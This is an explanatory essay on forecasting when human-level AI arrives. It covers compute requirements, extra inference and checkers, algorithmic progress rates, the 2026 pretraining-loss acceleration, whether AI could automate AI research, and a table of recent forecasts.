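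The source of some of the training is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's models in related work, appeared to suggest that the company had benefited from that work. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the work before it was released. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from such use helped improve its models.

### Tasks without a checker

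Mathematics suits extra inference unusually well. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, can check every step of an argument, so a wrong attempt wastes little more than the compute that produced it. Quanta Magazine notes that people still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant to prove. That is much easier than finding the proof.

However, the full Lean check came after the 88 hours and took another 17 hours. During the search, the agents seem to have relied largely on their own judgement of which unfinished arguments were promising. That is some reason to think extra inference can also help where no complete checker exists, at least in subjects where the model has learned to judge its own work well.

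An unreliable checker quickly limits the benefit of extra attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one, so only about 9 percent of the accepted answers will be right. A better checker would raise that share, but making a million attempts instead of a thousand would not.

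Much ordinary work has this problem. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and a manager may not notice that a report omitted something important. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of ability. The result shows that the success in mathematics has not carried over to all office work, though the test did not measure how much extra inference would help.

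In February 2026, Ord argued in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* that RL, and to a lesser degree extra inference, work only for abilities whose results can be verified. More abilities could become verifiable as developers write more automatic tests or train models to grade work. How quickly that happens probably matters more for replacing human workers than the exact exchange rate between inference and training in mathematics.

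### When the output becomes training data

A developer can also use extra inference to improve the next model. AlphaGo Zero shows how this works. Forethought describes the cycle in these steps:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search uses the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produces better moves than the network would choose alone.
3. The program plays 25,000 games against itself this way.
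4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games. The cycle then starts again with the improved network.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human Go players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the usual rating formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network had therefore learned much of what the search found, but far from all of it.

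Language-model developers can do something similar by generating many solutions, keeping the good ones and training on them. The next model may then reach the same answers with less reasoning. Epoch AI notes that smaller models can also learn from a leading model's written reasoning. This is one reason the cost of a given ability falls, since the developer pays for the long reasoning once and saves on every later use.

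It is uncertain whether repeated cycles could take language models as far as they took AlphaGo Zero. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a language model might stop improving after a few cycles. Ruiloba Portilla finds that small models and falling costs have made the process more practical, but public data don't show whether companies are using it.

Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. Suppose the example model generates 100 trillion tokens and its developer keeps the best 1 percent. Generating the full set takes 2e26 FLOP, more than the model's original training. Training a model of the same size on the remaining trillion tokens takes only 6e24 FLOP. A 6ND estimate of the new model's training compute would include about 3 percent of the compute used to produce the data and train on it.

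## How to turn compute estimates into dates, and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasters estimate a date by combining the compute needed for training with how quickly the supply of compute is growing. Cotra's method has five steps.

1. Give each possible requirement a probability, as she did with her six anchors.
2. For each future year, estimate how much the biggest spender will put into a single training run.
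3. Multiply that budget by the number of FLOP a dollar will buy in that year.
4. Multiply again by the improvement in algorithms since the year whose algorithms the requirement assumes. The result is the effective compute.
5. Add up the probabilities of all the requirements that effective compute has passed. The total is the chance that somebody could afford to train the system by that year, and the median forecast is the year in which it reaches 50 percent.

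For an illustration, let the largest run at the start of 2027 use 1e27 FLOP. That is roughly what two years of four- to fivefold growth would add to the 5e25 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the start of 2025. If spending triples each year, a dollar buys a third more computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Then:

Years = log10(requirement / 1e27) / log10(12)

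If growth continues at this rate, developers would reach 1e30 FLOP in 2.8 years (late 2029) and 1e36 FLOP in 8.3 years (spring 2035). Each further order of magnitude would take about 11 months, so a thousandfold error in the requirement would move the date by less than three years.

The compute requirement and the starting point have to assume algorithms from the same year. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and six years of threefold annual improvement would make one operation today worth about 700 of hers. In 2020-equivalent operations, the starting point is 7e29, so her medium-horizon figure of 3e34 is about four years away, rather than the seven years a forecaster would get without converting.

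### Which input moves the date most

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* estimated about threefold.

A lower figure comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They trained small models, using up to 1e19 FLOP, with combinations of the model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

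The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row. That row uses the rates Cotra assumed in 2020 for the years after 2025: spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and algorithms improve by 30 percent a year.

| Change to the example | Years to 1e30 | Years to 1e36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year | 2.8 | 8.5 |
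| Algorithms improve fourfold a year | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Spending grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Spending stops growing after three years | 2.8 | 12.6 |
| Cotra's rates of growth | 7.8 | 23 |

Epoch AI's latest figures hardly change the projected date. Raising the assumed training requirement from 1e30 to 1e36 FLOP delays it by five and a half years, more than any disagreement about current growth rates does. A halt in spending growth has the next largest effect, and spending growth is certain to slow somewhat if the requirement is high. If OpenAI's compute commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 tripled every year, it would pass $36 trillion in 2032, more than the United States economy now produces in a year.

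The inputs also affect one another. *GATE* calculates spending within the model. Automation raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more AI. The model leaves out the supply of data, which could slow this cycle. Spending may also affect progress in algorithms, because some algorithms may help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a run of 1e20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. If much of the progress is of this kind, a halt in spending would slow the improvement in algorithms too, and the 12.6 years in the table would be too few. Such algorithms could also explain why Patel and Han measured such slow progress with small models.

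### What happened when computers passed the lower estimates

In 1988, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010. He was about right on the hardware. IBM's Roadrunner, which cost roughly $100 million, reached 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008, so $10 million bought about 1e14 FLOP/s, his estimate for the brain. But software still fell well short of human ability. A paper published that year reported a program that could tell cats from dogs in photographs 83 percent of the time.

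A single chip reached 1e15 FLOP/s in 2022, when Nvidia released the H100. That April, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Its training took about 2.5e24 FLOP, or 2.5 times the simplest lifetime estimate of 1e24 FLOP. PaLM could explain jokes and solved 58 percent of a set of primary-school word problems, but neither PaLM nor any other program that ran on an H100 could do most jobs.

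If Carlsmith's central estimate is about right, this is strong evidence against using hardware parity to date human-level AI. It also shows that 1e24 FLOP wasn't enough with the methods of 2022. Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor had a median of 1e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the largest training runs came close to that around the start of 2025, but the economy did not start growing ten times faster. This was not very surprising, because Cotra had given the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

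Byrnes replies that the right algorithm was missing. Running the wrong program on a fast enough computer would produce just what people saw in 2022. The record can't refute this, but it is evidence that the algorithm isn't easy to find. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have thought it equally likely that researchers had a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of finding the algorithm each year. After four years without it, the forecaster should lower the probability of the 20 percent case from 50 percent to about 31 percent. The evidence is weaker if few people were looking for a brain-like algorithm, and Byrnes thinks most of the field was busy with language models.

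### How Cotra's forecast has fared

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040. One reason was that she now thought a system that could do most AI research might be enough to transform the economy, even if it couldn't learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The very long horizons she associated with meta-learning therefore mattered less.

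*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies Cotra's low estimate of algorithmic progress as her biggest miss. She assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was 200 percent, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 4,000 over ten years. Keeping her middle requirement of 3e34 FLOP, but growing effective compute 12-fold a year from GPT-3's 3e23 in 2020, covers the eleven orders of magnitude in about ten years, which gives 2030.

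That calculation doesn't show that 2030 is right, because it replaces a wide distribution with one number. She put 35 percent of her probability on long horizons, on evolution, or on nothing she considered being enough. Her report now looks much more useful for organising the question than for supplying dates, since a reader can replace the growth rates and keep the rest. Nobody has been able to check the compute requirements. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and won't have one for human-level AI until somebody builds it.

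### Who gets there first, and how suddenly

If training takes 1e33 FLOP or more, a few rich developers will build human-level AI first, and progress will depend on investment. Other people could anticipate it, because the data centres take years to build and are too expensive to hide. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel discuss how OpenAI and Anthropic could control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. The two companies can outbid their rivals because they earn more from each chip. If training takes this much compute, a chip shortage or a loss of investor confidence would delay human-level AI, and governments would have only a handful of companies to watch.

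If human-level AI could come from a brain-like algorithm that needs little compute, its date would depend on when someone discovers that algorithm. The five steps would then be of little use, because effective compute has already passed the requirement. The forecaster would instead need an annual probability of discovery. The median wait is under 7 years at 10 percent a year, about 14 years at 5 percent, and about 34 years at 2 percent. Trends in chip prices don't help the forecaster choose among these probabilities.

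The change could also be very sudden, since the chips would already be in place. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed perform 1e24 FLOP in seven hours. Training would take longer than that if its steps have to run in sequence, but probably not decades. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive system of this kind to one that far surpasses people would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

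A small group could make such a discovery, but it might not stay ahead. Once the method leaked, the companies with the most chips could run the most copies. Reducing the compute needed for training increases the number of groups that could build the first system much more than the number that could use it on a large scale.

### The acceleration of 2026

On November 22, OpenAI published a rare record of how its base models have improved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use a measure called log-perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This is the loss that scaling laws predict. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability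 of 37 percent for the right token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 percent), and a model at about 0.76 (47 percent) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss scores for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen part of the company's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

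Steady growth in compute should produce the opposite pattern, because each tenfold increase achieves less than the one before. By the Chinchilla formula, it removes about 30 percent of the loss that training can still remove. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, instead of around three years at the old rate.

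Any forecast that extends the new line depends on what caused the bend. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the backlog at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, when the curve bends, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the line should flatten in 2027, when the backlog runs out. The chart leaves out training compute, as Raschka notes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms.

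Measurement could also partly explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Ord worries that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

Even an accurate loss curve is an incomplete guide to ability. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but was far more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing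 the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out the reinforcement-learning stage altogether.

Direct measures of ability have also accelerated, but less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and that these models have followed a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation for why the loss curve bends in 2026 while two indices of ability don't is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which loss doesn't measure.

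METR also spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI help with research. Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost a year later, in which case the doubling is no reason to expect another.

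### Current forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in subjects with checkable answers and what that progress implies for AI research.

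Two weeks later he hosted a discussion between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Forecast of | Date |
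|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Thomas Kwa of METR, February 2026 | Automation of 99 percent of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 (median) |
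| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

Kwa's date comes from a model with only eight parameters, published in METR's *Notes*. The superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the experts answered a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. Their dates assume that the forecast event happens this century, and "top" means the 90th percentile. The 2023 figures come from a survey that Sarma and colleagues review.

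Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates 69 years apart for two targets that sound nearly the same, and Sarma and colleagues report that wording alone can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. But forecasters also disagree about the same target. In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people could then do remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away.

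Most revisions have moved the forecast dates earlier. The survey's median for machines better than people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Cotra's median moved ten years earlier in two years. Forecasters who can predict that they will move a date earlier should do so now, which is a reason to lean somewhat earlier than the later medians in the table. This doesn't justify extrapolating the revisions, because a few more of the same size would put the date in the past.

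### Whether inefficient learners could automate the research

Patel still thinks the models lack basic abilities to learn, and says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that this makes them less productive. He also says there that it is totally wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being an exception.

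A training experiment returns a number that shows whether a change helped, so models can practise on it as they practise on mathematics. Even inefficient practice can be worthwhile, because every copy of the model shares the resulting skill. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), reports that in October OpenAI's agents independently completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

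But a better way to learn from few examples may be harder to find than a way to lower the loss. Its advantage might appear only over months of varied work, or only in very large models, which would make each test slow and expensive. Patel and Han's result suggests another difficulty. If most past progress came from better data, automated researchers who continue in the same way will produce better datasets, and each new job will still need its own dataset.

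Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models do more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The middle link is the doubtful one, because researchers also need compute for experiments. If 30 percent of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast researchers could make it only 3.3 times faster. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which Davidson takes as evidence against the most extreme version of this bottleneck. This doesn't settle whether compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Davidson thinks the evidence on an intelligence explosion is still inconclusive.

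If faster research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress in the example from the beginning, from threefold to ninefold a year, developers would reach 1e30 effective FLOP in 1.9 years instead of 2.8. For 1e36, the limit on algorithmic improvement matters more than its speed. *GATE*'s default limit is 10,000-fold, which covers four of the nine orders of magnitude needed. Chips and spending would have to supply the other five, which takes 8.3 years at fourfold growth a year, however fast algorithms improve.

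That limit applies to improvements in roughly the present way of training. If researchers found a method as efficient as the brain's, they would no longer need 1e36. A company that had automated its research by spending heavily could then have both a learning method that needs very little compute and millions of chips ready to run it. Byrnes expects a lucky idea to lead to the same situation.
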